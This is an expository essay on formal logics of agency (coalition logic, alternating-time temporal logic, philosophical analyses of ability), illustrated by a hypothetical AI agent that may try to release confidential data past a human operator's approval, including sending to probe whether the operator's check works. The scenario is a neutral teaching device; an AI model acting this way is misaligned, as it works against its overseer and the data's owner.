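# Ability and intention in formal logics of agency: what an AI system can bring about and what it intends

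## Two questions about an agent: what it can do and what it is trying to do

Formal logics of agency are symbolic languages for stating exactly what agents can bring about, do, believe and intend. Philosophers use them to analyse action and responsibility, and computer scientists use them to specify and check multi-agent systems, in which several programs, machines or people act in the same environment. An agent here is anything that a modeller treats as choosing between actions, such as a person, a program or an AI system. In *Logical Methods for Specification and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems*, Jamroga (2015) suggests that the only essential feature of an agent is that it acts, and that other traits commonly ascribed to agents, such as autonomy, goal-directedness and rationality, are secondary.

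We can ask of any agent which outcomes it has the power to secure and which it is trying to secure. These questions are easy to confuse in everyday speech. Someone who hears that an AI system "won't leak the data" may take this to mean that the system has no way of leaking it, or that it could leak it but doesn't want to. The first claim is about the system's skills, permissions and surroundings, the second is about its aims, and good evidence for one may be very weak evidence for the other.

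### The release example

An AI agent, a, handles requests for a confidential data set, and a human operator, h, oversees the agent. For each request, a chooses between *send* and *hold*, while h chooses between *approve* and *block*. They choose at the same moment, without seeing each other's choice. The data goes out only if a sends and h approves. Let p be the statement "the data is out".

| | h approves | h blocks |
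|---|---|---|
| **a sends** | data goes out (p) | data stays in (not-p) |
| **a holds** | data stays in (not-p) | data stays in (not-p) |

Suppose that a is trying to get the data out. It picks *send*, the only action that can lead to release. But *send* fails if h blocks, and *hold* always fails, so a intends p without being able to guarantee it. People are often in this position, for example when they apply for a job that only an employer can give them.

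Agent a can guarantee the other outcome, not-p, because if it holds, the data stays in whatever h does. Even an a that wants the data out and sends at every opportunity could have kept it in each time. So a can guarantee not-p without intending it.

The asymmetry comes from the release rule, which requires both agents to approve. The operator, like a, can therefore prevent release but cannot force it. Together the two can guarantee either result. Logicians call any set of agents considered as acting together a coalition. The members need not have agreed on anything or share an aim. The coalition of a and h can guarantee release even if the two have never exchanged a message, because some pair of their actions produces it. A single agent counts as a coalition, and so does the empty set, which can guarantee only what will happen whatever anybody does. In this example the empty coalition can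 guarantee neither p nor not-p.

The row a picks doesn't establish what it intends, because the table is the same whatever a's reason for picking it. For example, a might send to find out whether the operator's check works, fully expecting a block. Or it might hold to save computing time, and keep the data in only as a by-product.

### States, actions and strategies

The release example is a small instance of a concurrent game structure, the most popular kind of model for logics of strategic ability. Jamroga writes such a structure as (Agt, St, Act, d, o). Agt is the set of agents, St is the set of states, and Act is the set of actions. A state is everything the model represents about the situation at one moment. The function d gives the actions available to each agent in each state, and there is always at least one. All agents act at once, and the transition function o takes the current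 state and one action per agent and returns exactly one next state.

For the release example three states are enough:

- In q0 a request is pending. Here a has *send* and *hold*, h has *approve* and *block*, and p is false.
- In q1 the data is out, and p is true. The structure gets there in one way: o(q0, send, approve) = q1.
- In q2 the data has stayed in, and p is false. The other three combinations of actions lead here.

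Nothing further happens after q1 or q2, so each agent has a single idle action there and the state repeats for ever.

The textbook chapter *Alternating-Time Temporal Logics* (2016) presents these structures as models of open systems, meaning computers, devices or agents that interact with an environment. What happens next in an open system depends partly on others, so a claim about what one component can achieve must hold whatever the others may do.

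A strategy is a rule that tells an agent which action to take in every situation it may meet. (Researchers in automated planning call this a conditional plan.) In the release example, agent a makes only one decision, so its strategies are just *send* and *hold*. Longer interactions need rules that cover more than one decision, as in an example from Jamroga. Two robots stand at a carriage that moves round a loop with three positions, 0, 1 and 2. Robot 1 can push clockwise or wait, and robot 2 can push anticlockwise or wait. They are equally strong, so the carriage stays where it is if both push or both wait. Neither robot can keep the carriage at position 0 by itself, because the other can wait when it pushes and push when it waits, but the two can keep it there together.

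However, if the carriage starts at 0, robot 1 can keep it away from position 1 for ever without robot 2's help, by waiting when the carriage is at 0 and pushing when it is at 2. From 0 the carriage can then only stay or move to 2, and from 2 it can only stay or return to 0. Robot 1 cannot guarantee this by repeating a single action. If robot 1 always waits, robot 2 can push the carriage from 0 to 2 and then to 1, and if robot 1 always pushes, the carriage reaches 1 as soon as robot 2 waits.

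An agent "has" a strategy, in this sense, if such a rule exists among its options, even if the agent has not adopted it or thought of it. The plain version of the model also assumes that every agent always knows the current state. In the release example, a knows that a request is pending but cannot see what h is choosing.

The structure does not represent what the agents want. Jamroga distinguishes a strategic game frame, which consists of players, actions and outcomes, from a strategic game, which adds each player's ranking of the outcomes. His example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect. Both get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect; a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Removing these payoffs removes the dilemma but leaves the four outcomes, and each player can still narrow the result to two of them. New payoffs that made both players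 strongly prefer to cooperate would not change their powers either. Similarly, the release table stays the same whether agent a strongly wants to release data or strongly wants not to. A preference is not yet an intention, since an agent may prefer an outcome and do nothing about it, but changing what a intends also leaves the table the same.

### Modal operators

The letter p and the words "not", "and" and "or" are not enough to state facts like these in a formal language, so modal logic adds operators, which are symbols placed in front of a statement to say that it must hold, may hold, will hold, or holds in somebody's view. The basic pair is □, "necessarily", and ◇, "possibly". A model consists of a set of possible worlds (or states) and a relation that fixes which worlds are accessible from which. □p is true at a world if p is true at every world accessible from it, and ◇p is true if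 p is true at one or more of them. Each operator can be defined using the other, because p is necessary exactly when not-p is impossible.

The meaning of □ and ◇ depends on how one reads "accessible". If it means "could be the next state", the states accessible from q0 are q1 and q2, so ◇p is true (release may come next) and □p is false (it need not). If it means "compatible with what a believes", □p means "a believes that p". One language can contain several such operators, each with its own accessibility relation.

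The formula ◇p means that release may happen, but it doesn't specify whether a or anyone else could make it happen. Jamroga illustrates this gap with a team of robots that enter a burning house to rescue people. A logic of time and knowledge can express "the robots may rescue this person" but not "the robots are able to rescue this person", because it has no notion of ability. Logics of strategic ability add an operator for this, ⟨⟨C⟩⟩, which means "coalition C has a strategy that guarantees the following, whatever the other agents do".

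### Two traditions

In *Intentions and Strategies in Game-Like Scenarios* (2005), Jamroga, van der Hoek and Wooldridge divide the logics that bear on the two questions into two traditions. The first is what they call "mentalistic" logics of rational agency, which characterise agents by attitudes such as belief, desire and intention (BDI). The second is logics of games, for which their main example is alternating-time temporal logic (ATL).

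A statement in the mentalistic tradition describes an agent's state of mind, such as "a believes that h will approve" or "a intends that the data be out." Two AI agents with the same permissions and operator could differ in every such statement. Whether an artificial system has states of mind in any full sense is open to dispute, and the logic does not settle it. Logicians in this tradition assume that some of these statements are true of the agent, then work out how they relate to one another and what follows from them.

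Statements in the strategic tradition describe the structure of the situation. Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman (2002), in *Alternating-time temporal logic*, present ATL as a third way of talking about the possible courses of events, which they call paths. In the older linear-time logics, a formula implicitly covers all the paths that a system can generate. Branching-time logics let one say explicitly that all paths have some property or that some path has it. ATL picks out the paths that are possible outcomes of a game. For instance, if a plays *hold* in q0, this rules out the path through q1 and leaves only the path through q2, along which the data stays in. Establishing this requires the release rule and the list of actions, but no information about a's aims.

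Researchers in this field once aimed to address both questions. Jamroga traces attempts in AI to formalise ability back at least to a 1969 paper by John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, who wanted a program that would decide what to do by proving that a strategy achieves a goal. Such a program needs a goal as well as a strategy. Jamroga, van der Hoek and Wooldridge likewise hold that a successful formalism for multi-agent systems would ideally cover both traditions.

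The border between the two depends partly on which actions the modeller lists as open to an agent. Suppose that training has left agent a with a disposition never to choose *send*. One modeller keeps *send* on the list and treats the effect of training as a fact about how a behaves. Another removes *send*, and in her model even a and h together can no longer bring about release. Neither modeller has made a logical mistake, but the second model can't be used to find out what a could do after further training or a change of aims. Jamroga and colleagues treat intentions in the first way. They keep the actions that an agent does not intend in the model, and the agent may come to intend them later. They contrast this with an earlier treatment of commitment that deletes the unintended choices, which makes the commitment irrevocable.

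### What the agent will in fact do

A third question is what can happen when agents act on their intentions, and answers to the first two do not settle it. Jamroga and colleagues describe a rocket that flies between London and Paris. Agent 1 can load cargo, unload it or move the rocket. Agent 2 can unload or move, and agent 3 can load or refuel. Any of them can also idle, and each flight uses up the fuel. Agents 2 and 3 together can keep the rocket in London forever, and at every moment they can still get it to Paris. If the rocket starts in London with an empty tank and agent 3 carries out an intention to idle at every step, the rocket never leaves, because nobody else can refuel it. An observer who watched a thousand steps would see no flight, but would be wrong to conclude that the agents could not make one.

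The inference from "agent 3 intends to idle" to "the tank stays empty" needs the premise that agents do only what they intend, which Jamroga and colleagues state openly. Given this premise, the only possible courses of events are those that match the agents' intentions. The assumption is convenient in a model but unreliable in practice, because people slip and change their minds, and software has bugs. It also applies only to intended actions, not intended results. If a intends to send, the premise implies that a sends, but whether the data goes out still depends on h.

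So all three answers can differ in a single round. Suppose agent a tries to get the data out and h blocks it. The agent aimed for p, but not-p was the only one of the two results it could have guaranteed. Not-p happened, but not because a used its power to bring it about.

Forecasting the result requires knowing how the other agents are likely to behave, which an analysis of guarantees deliberately excludes. Jamroga's (2004) thesis, *Using Multiple Models of Reality*, contrasts two ways in which an agent can model its surroundings. One usually assumes the worst possible response from the rest of the world and so gives a lower bound on what the agent can achieve. The other is adaptive: the agent uses statistics or machine learning to learn from data how its environment actually behaves. Suppose h has approved 95 of the last 100 requests. On an adaptive model, release is likely if a sends.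 On the worst-case model, a still cannot guarantee release, because h can block the next request whatever it has approved before. The forecast is more informative while h keeps to its habits. If h changes them, the forecast fails, but a can still guarantee that the data stays in by holding. Jamroga proposes combining the two kinds of model, so that an agent can exploit what it has learned and stay relatively secure if that turns out to be wrong.

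Other agents may also react. Van der Hoek, Jamroga and Wooldridge (2005), in *A Logic for Strategic Reasoning*, describe strategic reasoning as choosing a strategy based on what others will probably do, including how one's own choice will affect theirs. That effect is absent within one round of the release example, because the two agents choose at the same time, but it could be large over many rounds. An operator who has approved a few releases that went badly may start to block more often, and the old approval rate would then be a poor guide to the operator's next decision.

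A record of outcomes alone can mislead for a related reason. Suppose the data has never gone out. This could be because a always holds, or because a always sends and h always blocks. If a more lenient operator replaces h and a carries on as before, the data still never goes out in the first case, but in the second it goes out the first time the new operator approves.

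## Possibility, trying and ability in philosophy

The operator ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ expresses ability as a guarantee, but in everyday speech we use "can" more loosely. We say that a footballer can score from thirty metres without meaning that she scores every time. Philosophers have long tried to state what must be true of a person S for "S can do A" to be true. Some say it must be possible for S to do A, others that S must have a choice that guarantees A, and others that S would do A if S tried.

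### Ability as a kind of possibility

The simplest proposal is to read "can" as ◇, "possibly". Mandelkern (2024), in *The existential theory and Kenny's challenges*, traces it to the logician Georg Henrik von Wright, who in 1951 treated "Jones can speak German" as "it is possible for Jones to make himself understood in German". The proposal needs some limit, because almost anything is possible in some sense. David Lewis supplied one in 1976 by suggesting that a person can do whatever fits with certain facts, and that the context settles which facts count. Lewis can speak Finnish, unlike an ape, if only anatomy counts, but he can't if his lack of training counts as well. In modal logic, the facts that count determine which worlds are accessible, and S can do A if S does A in at least one accessible world.

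In the release example, the analysis implies that agent a can get the data out, since in one possible future a sends it and the operator h approves. That already seems to count too much as ability. In *Human abilities and dynamic modalities* (1976), Anthony Kenny argued more generally that some laws that hold for ◇ fail for ability, so a better choice of accessible worlds would not fix the analysis.

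One of these laws is p → ◇p, "if p is true, then p is possible". Logicians call it T, and it holds whenever every world is accessible from itself. Applied to ability, it becomes "whoever does a thing is able to do it". Kenny's counterexample is a hopeless darts player who hits the bull's-eye once in a lifetime and can't repeat it. Another is his own spelling of "seize". He was never sure whether the e or the i came first, so he guessed, and he was right fifty times in a hundred. Each time he was right, he spelled the word correctly without being able to spell it. (He also mentions Pope Pius XII, who gave speeches in English that he had learned by heart. That case is less convincing, because luck had nothing to do with it and the Pope could have given the same speech again the next day.)

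A defender of the possibility view can give up T, since K, the weakest of the standard modal logics, doesn't include it. But Mandelkern points out that if the accessible worlds are those that share certain facts with ours, our own world is always one of them. T then follows, so the defender would have to hold fixed something that isn't a fact to avoid it.

Kenny's card example is harder to answer. In the version in Mandelkern's *Chance, Ability, and Control* (2024), Alice shuffles a pack, puts it face down and draws a card at random. She is able to draw a card that is red or black. But she doesn't seem able to draw a red card, or able to draw a black one, because she has no control over the colour. This is a counterexample to the law ◇(p ∨ q) → (◇p ∨ ◇q), where ∨ means "or".

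To prove the law, suppose that ◇(p ∨ q) is true. Then p or q is true at some accessible world. If p is true there, ◇p is true, and if q is true there, ◇q is true. The proof works whichever worlds are accessible, so the law holds even in K. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) explains, anyone who accepts Kenny's judgement about the cards must therefore deny that "can" means "does so at some accessible world".

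Reading "can" as □, "necessarily", doesn't work either. Kenny considered a reading on which a person can do whatever they do in every world where they exercise all of their abilities. But John is able to be a smoker and able to be a non-smoker, and there is no world in which he is both. Kenny suspected that "can" combines two ideas, possibility and action, and suggested a separate symbol for each, as in ◇Dp, "it is possible that I bring it about that p".

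### A choice that makes sure of the result

Mark Brown (1988) worked out a repair along these lines in *On the logic of ability*. Accessibility in standard modal logic relates a world to single worlds, but Brown relates a world to sets of worlds, or clusters. A person can bring it about that A if A is true at every world in some relevant cluster. We can think of each cluster as an option and its worlds as the ways that option may turn out. The definition then has the pattern "there is a choice such that, for all results, A", where "there is" works like ◇ and "for all" works like □.

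In the release example, the cluster for *send* contains one world where the data goes out and one where it stays in. In the cluster for *hold*, the data stays in at both worlds. So under both Brown's "can" and ⟨⟨C⟩⟩, a can keep the data in but can't get it out.

The same pattern applies to the darts player. If his only relevant option is to throw, its cluster contains a few worlds in which the dart hits the bull's-eye and many in which it misses. Even if the dart hits in the actual world, it doesn't hit in every world in the cluster, so doing A doesn't imply being able to do A.

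Suppose Alice's option is to take the top card. The option's cluster contains worlds in which the card is red and worlds in which it is black. "Red or black" is true at all of them, but "red" and "black" are each true at only some. The proof of the "or" law does not carry over to clusters because it relied on a single world, where one side of the "or" had to be true.

Brown's "can" also differs from □, because John has one option on which he smokes and another on which he doesn't, but no option on which he does both.

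| Law, with the operator in place of "can" | ◇ | □ | Brown's "can" |
|---|---|---|---|
| If p, then can p | only if every world is accessible from itself | no | no |
| If can (p or q), then can p or can q | yes | no | no |
| If can p and can q, then can (p and q) | no | yes | no |
| If can p, then can (p or q) | yes | yes | yes |

Brown's answer to the card example depends on what we put into the clusters. Once Alice has shuffled, every card has a definite position. If she may take any card and we hold the order of the pack fixed, she has a choice that is certain to give her a red card. It might be the ninth card from the top, but she doesn't know which choice it is. To get Kenny's result, each cluster must also include the orders of the pack that Alice can't rule out.

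In ordinary speech, we sometimes count people as able to do something even when they don't know which action would achieve it, and sometimes we don't. *Agentive Modals* (Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan 2016) discusses an example from Timothy Williamson in which one of 100 buttons wins a prize and Lizzie, who gets one try, doesn't know which. A bystander who knows that the seventh button wins can truly say that Lizzie can win, since she only has to push that button. In another version, Lizzie is in a falling plane, where one button turns on the autopilot and the other 99 ignite the fuel. If the crew ask whether anyone can turn on the autopilot, she shouldn't answer "I can!"

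Brown also keeps the last law in the table, which Kenny rejected. Kenny granted that the President of the United States has the power to bring it about that Moscow is destroyed, but denied that the President has the power to bring it about that Moscow either is or isn't destroyed. On Brown's definition, anyone with any option has this second power. Mandelkern accepts the objection for "can bring it about that" but is less sure that it applies to plain "can". The objection matters little if "can" means "has a guarantee of", because something that is certain anyway is guaranteed without any effort.

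Mandelkern and colleagues object that Brown's definition gives the wrong meaning to "cannot but". If Ginger cannot but eat another cookie, she will eat one whatever she tries to do. Brown's definition requires only that she has no option that rules out eating one, which is closer to "she might eat another cookie". In the release example, a has no option that rules out the data staying in, but it doesn't follow that a "cannot but" keep it in, since a may send it and h may approve. This is a good reason to doubt that Brown has captured the English meaning, but it is still worth knowing whether an agent has an option that rules something out.

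### What S would do if S tried

On Brown's definition, a darts champion who misses one throw in fifty is unable to hit the bull's-eye. An older tradition, going back to David Hume, links ability to the will instead. In 1912, G. E. Moore proposed that a person could have acted differently if they would have done so had they chosen to. Kittle (2023), in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*, recounts how later philosophers replaced choosing with trying, partly because we do some things without first choosing to. On the resulting conditional analysis, S can do A if and only if S would do A if S tried.

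On a standard account, such a conditional is true if S does A in the world most like ours in which S tries. The conditional analysis fits many ordinary judgements. Mandelkern and colleagues imagine a small child, Susie, who says she can hit the bull's-eye on her next throw. She is plainly right on the possibility view, since it is possible that she will hit it, but on the conditional analysis she is right only if she would hit it if she tried, which is far from clear.

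Keith Lehrer argued in 1968 that the conditional can be true of someone who lacks the ability. He imagined being offered a bowl of red sweets while having a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. Mandelkern and colleagues call the person in this example Larry. If Larry tried to take a sweet, he would succeed, because his arm works and the bowl is within reach. But he can't bring himself to try, so it seems wrong to say that he can take one. (Mandelkern and colleagues aren't certain that the conditional is true of somebody with such a phobia, but they accept it for the sake of argument.)

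Donald Davidson thought the trouble came from using a verb like "try", because we can always ask whether the person is able to try. He proposed that someone can do A intentionally if they would do A given beliefs and desires that make A reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that the same problem arises, because Larry would take a sweet if he wanted one, but his phobia prevents him from wanting one.

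Mandelkern and colleagues change the condition differently. They say S can do A if some action is practically available to S and S would do A if S tried *that* action. An action is typically practically available if S could reasonably decide on it as a way of doing A, or of not doing A. It wouldn't be reasonable for Larry to decide to take a sweet, so that action isn't available to him.

Kittle replies that Larry may not know that he has a phobia. Larry could then deliberate and reasonably decide to take a sweet, but still be unable to try. Kittle also argues that trying-based analyses are circular. Their defenders usually treat trying as acting under another description. Asking whether Larry can try is then another way of asking the original question, whether he can act, and a condition that answered it would make the conditional redundant.

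Mandelkern and colleagues say they want to clarify ability, not reduce it to something else. In *Agentive Modals and Agentive Modality*, Kearl and Wallace accept that a theory of what "can" means may take the ability to perform basic actions for granted, but they argue that an explanation of what ability is may not. Kittle's objection is therefore more damaging to an explanation of ability than to a theory of what "can" means. A concurrent game structure also takes basic actions for granted.

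### The missed putt

The conditional can also be false of someone who has the ability. Suppose a good golfer tries to make an easy putt and misses. She was presumably able to make it, but it isn't true that she would have made it if she had tried, because the world most like ours in which she tries is our own, and there she misses.

One reply distinguishes general from specific ability. A trained tennis player who is miles from any court, without a racquet or ball, has the general ability to serve. When she stands at the service line with a racquet and ball, she also has the specific ability, because she has everything she needs to serve. A defender of the conditional analysis can say that the golfer kept her general ability to make such putts but lacked the specific ability to make this one. The conditional is then an analysis of specific ability only.

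Mandelkern and colleagues can sometimes grant the specific ability too. In their version, Jones, a skilled golfer, aims left of a tree and a freak gust carries the ball off course. He would have made the shot if he had aimed right. Aiming right was an available action, at least if we describe it with all the facts in view, so he was able to make the shot. This reply works only if there was a better action he could have tried. When the basketball player Stephen Curry knows exactly what to do but is too tired to do it, they conclude that he wasn't able to make that particular shot.

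Mandelkern and colleagues' analysis starts, as Brown's does, with "there is an action such that", but it then considers one closest world for each action, while Brown considers every way the option may turn out. In a single world the card is either red or black, so Kenny's "or" law holds again. Mandelkern and colleagues accept this for a single draw. On their view, a person can draw a red card or can draw a black card, even if there is no fact about which. They reject the law only for general ability, since someone may normally be able to draw a red or black card without normally being able to draw a red one or normally being able to draw a black one.

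*Agents' Abilities* (Jaster 2020) replaces the single closest world with a success rate. In a simplified form, S has the ability to do A if S does A in a high enough proportion of the relevant possible situations in which S intends to do A. The golfer can therefore miss one putt and still have the ability if she makes most such putts, while one hit is not enough to give the darts player the ability. If Alice draws at random from a full pack, she gets a red card in half of the situations, a black card in half, and a red or black card in all. With any threshold above one half, she is able to draw a red or black card but not able to draw a red one or a black one. Jaster's view therefore agrees with Kenny's about both the darts and the cards without requiring guaranteed success.

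The threshold is hard to set. Mandelkern and colleagues suggest that succeeding half the time may be enough for Curry to count as able to make a very risky shot. But Kenny, who also spelled "seize" correctly half the time, insisted that he couldn't spell it. So no single threshold works for every task, and Jaster accordingly treats ability as a matter of degree that also depends on context. Larry remains a difficult case because he might succeed every time he intended to take a sweet. To avoid counting him as able, we have to require that he has that intention in some of the relevant situations, and hold his phobia fixed so that he has it in none of them.

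### Luck and control

Some of the disagreement about the bull's-eye comes from a further ambiguity in the word "able". Someone who rolls a six with a fair die had what Alfred Mele calls the simple ability to roll it, because they did roll it. An intentional ability also requires some control over the result. Kenny's darts player has only the simple ability when he hits the bull's-eye.

*Agentive Modals*, which Mandelkern co-wrote, treated "I can" as an assurance that something is within the speaker's control, but his 2024 paper argues that specific ability doesn't require control. In his example, Susie hits the bull's-eye about once in a thousand throws, by luck. Mandelkern puts the probability that she will be able to hit it at 3 pm at 0.1%. If ability required control, the probability should be zero, because we know that she has no control. He relies on his own intuitions and an informal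 poll, so the evidence is suggestive at best. He also agrees that one success doesn't establish a general ability. If he is right, Kenny's darts example fails for the specific ability to hit the bull's-eye on one throw, though a lucky hit still gives no reason to rely on Susie's next throw.

### Two uses of "can"

On both the conditional analysis and Jaster's view, whether S is able to do A depends on what happens when S tries or intends to do it, though S need not want or attempt A to have the ability. Brown's definition uses only options and their results, so it makes no difference whether the agent would always take an option or never take it. Brown still has to decide whether taking a sweet is among Larry's options, just as the modeller of the release example had to decide whether to keep *send*.

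Brown's definition suits questions asked by people who need an assurance. If the owner of the data asks whether agent a can keep it in, she wants to know whether a has a choice that works whatever the operator does, and a good record isn't enough. The conditional analysis suits requests, such as "Can you pick Roger up from work?", and questions of blame, because in both we want to know what a person's effort would achieve. Kittle takes an example of the second kind from Ann Whittle, in which somebody has tied Ben, an excellent swimmer, to a chair while a child is drowning. Ben couldn't have saved the child, because his efforts would have failed, although he kept his general ability to swim. For skills such as speaking German, Jaster's success rate fits better than either, since we expect a competent speaker to manage most of the time.

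Some uses of "can't" don't fit this division. Mandelkern and colleagues give the example of John, who turns down dinner with Ann by saying "I'm not able to go; I'm going to a movie". He would get to dinner if he tried, and Ann can fairly reply that he only has to skip the movie. They explain his remark by saying that dinner isn't practically available to him while his decision stands. On that reading, John can change what he is able to do just by changing his intention. Anyone who wants to keep ability and intention separate should agree with Ann that John is able to go.

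We also use "can" for things that have no will, as when we say that an elevator can carry 3,000 pounds. Mandelkern and colleagues suggest that the elevator's operator does the trying. Kittle thinks this can't cover every case, since we also say that an asteroid, which nobody operates, can cause a mass extinction. The same problem arises when we apply the conditional analysis to a machine-learning model, because somebody first has to decide what would count as the model trying. Brown's definition doesn't require that decision, but the modeller still has to specify which options the model has and how each may turn out.

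## Ability as a strategy that guarantees an outcome

Brown's definition of ability, "there is a choice such that, for all results, A", describes one person facing an uncertain world. When several agents act at once, the result of each agent's choice depends on what the others choose. Pauly (2002), in *A Modal Logic for Coalitional Power in Games*, begins with a gap in models that treat each agent separately. Such a model may specify that agent 1 can bring about state s and agent 2 can bring about a different state t, but it does not specify what happens if both act at once. Pauly therefore has the actions of all the agents together determine the next state, as in the release table.

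### Coalition logic

Pauly's coalition logic contains letters such as p, the words "not", "and" and "or", and a new kind of formula, [C]φ, which means that coalition C can guarantee φ in the next state. Here C can be any coalition and φ any formula. More exactly, [C]φ is true at a state if the members of C have actions there, one each, that make φ true in the next state whatever the other agents do.

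Because φ can itself be a statement about ability, the language can describe how one agent's choice affects another agent's abilities. For example, [a][h]p means that a can act now so that h will then be able to guarantee p.

A model of coalition logic assigns a game to every state, and the game's outcomes are also states. Pauly notes that these games are strictly speaking only game forms, because they don't include preferences.

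### Alternating-time temporal logic

Coalition logic looks one step ahead at a time. Many questions about ability concern longer stretches, such as whether an agent can keep the data in for ever. In alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), Alur and colleagues combine the ability operator ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ with operators for time:

- X φ ("next"): φ is true in the next state.
- G φ ("always"): φ is true now and in every later state.
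- F φ ("eventually"): φ is true now or in some later state.
- φ U ψ ("until"): ψ is true now or later, and φ is true in every state before that.

The operator F ("eventually") is not needed, since F φ means the same as "true U φ". In ATL each of these operators must come directly after an ability operator, as in ⟨⟨a⟩⟩G not-p, which means "a can keep the data in forever". The formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩X φ means the same as Pauly's [C]φ, so coalition logic is the part of ATL that uses only "next".

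A richer language, ATL*, drops ATL's rule about where temporal operators can appear. It can therefore express properties that ATL cannot, such as that agent a has a strategy which ensures that either only finitely many requests go out or infinitely many of them succeed.

To say when ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ψ is true, Alur and colleagues first define the outcomes of a joint strategy. A joint strategy for C gives each member a strategy, which may take account of all the states visited so far. Its outcomes from state q are all the infinite paths that start at q and along which the members of C follow their strategies, while the other agents take any actions open to them. The definition is then:

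> ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ψ is true at q if and only if C has a joint strategy such that every outcome of that strategy from q satisfies ψ.

Alur and colleagues also describe this as a game between a protagonist, who plays for C, and an antagonist, who plays for all the other agents. In each round the protagonist chooses actions for the members of C, and then the antagonist chooses actions for the rest. The formula is true if the protagonist has a way to win whatever the antagonist does. The antagonist is only a way to cover everything the other agents might do, and those agents need not be hostile to C or coordinate with one another.

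The definition refers to states, actions, strategies and paths, but not to preferences, beliefs or intentions. Changing agent a's aims therefore does not change the truth value of any ATL formula.

The empty coalition controls nothing, so every path is an outcome and ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ψ means that ψ holds on all paths. When the coalition contains all the agents, each joint strategy leaves exactly one path, so ⟨⟨all agents⟩⟩ψ means that ψ holds on some path. The older branching-time logics could express only these two extremes.

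### The release example, formula by formula

At q0, where a request is pending, the release example gives these results:

| Formula | Value at q0 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| ⟨⟨a⟩⟩X p | false | *send* fails if h blocks, and *hold* always fails |
| ⟨⟨a⟩⟩X not-p | true | a can hold |
| ⟨⟨h⟩⟩X p | false | *approve* fails if a holds, and *block* always fails |
| ⟨⟨h⟩⟩X not-p | true | h can block |
| ⟨⟨a,h⟩⟩X p | true | a can send while h approves |
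| ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩X not-p | false | one of the four combinations releases the data |

We can check these in the release table. Agent a can guarantee a result if every cell in some row has that result, and h can guarantee it if every cell in some column does. Together they can guarantee it if at least one cell has it, while the empty coalition can guarantee it only if every cell in the table does.

The formula ⟨⟨a⟩⟩G not-p is also true at q0, because the data is in at q0 and, if a holds, the structure moves to q2 and stays there. If we changed the model so that a new request arrived whenever the data had stayed in, a could still keep the data in forever by holding every time. It still could not guarantee F p, because h might block every request.

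The difference between ⟨⟨a⟩⟩ and ⟨⟨a,h⟩⟩ has mattered in engineering. Alur and colleagues discuss a published check of Gigamax, a computer in which several processors share memory. One requirement was that no processor should ever be permanently shut out of a memory cell. The check used a branching-time formula, which required only that, at every point, processor a could eventually read and write if all the processors cooperated. The corresponding ATL formula requires that a can do so whatever the other processors do, which is closer to what the engineers wanted.

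Such a guarantee also holds when we put a component into a larger system. If the component can reach a goal whatever its environment does, it can still reach it when other components make up that environment. A goal that the component reaches on only some paths may become unreachable, because the other components may never take the steps those paths require.

### Principles that hold

Pauly gave a set of principles for coalition logic and proved it complete, which means that every formula true in all models follows from them. In ATL notation, they are:

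- **Trivial and impossible goals.** Every coalition can guarantee a statement that is always true, and no coalition can guarantee a contradiction.
- **Monotonicity.** If φ logically implies ψ, and C can guarantee φ, then C can guarantee ψ. An agent that can guarantee that the data stays in can also guarantee that the data stays in or the operator gets a warning.
- **Superadditivity.** If C can guarantee φ, D can guarantee ψ, and C and D have no members in common, then C and D together can guarantee "φ and ψ". Each coalition simply does its part.
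- **The empty and the grand coalition.** If the empty coalition cannot guarantee not-φ, then all the agents together can guarantee φ. When not-φ isn't certain, some combination of actions leads to φ, and the agents can choose it.

It follows that adding members to a coalition C never takes away a power, because superadditivity lets us combine what C can guarantee with a trivial goal that the new members can guarantee. It also follows that if C can guarantee φ, the remaining agents cannot guarantee not-φ. If they could, then by superadditivity all the agents together could guarantee "φ and not-φ", which is a contradiction.

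Superadditivity requires that the coalitions do not overlap. For example, the coalition of a and h can guarantee p and can guarantee not-p, but it cannot guarantee both at once because each member can take only one action.

The claim that larger coalitions never have less power may seem wrong, since adding members can make it harder for a group to act. *Collective Agency and Coalitional Power in Games* (2025) raises a related objection, that coalition logic takes the power to cooperate for granted. Its example is the 2020 attempt by OPEC+ oil producers to agree on production cuts. In a simplified game, Saudi Arabia and Russia each score 4 if both cut production while the United States keeps its own output low. But each is tempted to overproduce, and if both do, each scores only 2. The article argues that without binding agreements or credible penalties, we can't assume that the two countries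 have a joint power to cut.

This is a good objection to reading ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ as "C is a group that can decide and act as one". But the definition requires only that a suitable combination of actions exists, and Saudi Arabia and Russia have one even if neither trusts the other. The formula doesn't specify whether they will choose it, which depends on what they want and whether they can coordinate.

The principles also depend on how we model actions. In a concurrent game structure, every agent always has an action available, any available action of one agent can be combined with any available action of another, and each combination of one action per agent has exactly one result. *Completeness of coalition logics with seriality, independence of agents, or determinism* (2024) treats these as separate assumptions that a logic may include or leave out.

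Superadditivity assumes that actions can always be combined. Two passengers may each be able to take the last seat on a bus, but they can't both take it. The grand coalition principle assumes that each combination of actions has a single result. If a network fault sometimes stopped an approved release, the data might go out, but even a and h together could not guarantee that they would.

### Principles that fail

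When the coalition C includes every agent, ⟨⟨C⟩⟩X behaves like ◇ ("possibly") over the states that may come next, and when C is empty, it behaves like □ ("necessarily"). A law that holds for only one of ◇ and □ therefore can't hold for every coalition, which agrees with what Brown found for his "can".

One of them is the "or" law, which Kenny rejected because of the card example. The empty coalition can guarantee that the data will be out or in, but it can guarantee neither of these separately. The law does hold for the coalition of all agents, because their joint choice determines a single next state. Kenny's example fits this pattern. Alice can't choose the colour of her card because she doesn't control the order of the pack, which we could represent as a second player's choice.

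"φ happened" also does not imply "C could have guaranteed φ". If a sends and h approves, the data goes out, but a could not have guaranteed this.

### Computing who can guarantee what

If a structure has finitely many states, a program can find every state at which an ATL formula is true. Computer scientists call this model checking. The program works backwards from the goal, repeatedly finding the states from which a coalition C can force the *next* state into a given set S. Alur and colleagues call these states Pre(C, S).

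The method relies on the fact that C can guarantee that φ will eventually be true if and only if φ is already true or C can force a move to a state from which it can guarantee this. Laroussinie, Markey and Oreiby give the general form of this equivalence, for "until", in *On the Expressiveness and Complexity of ATL*.

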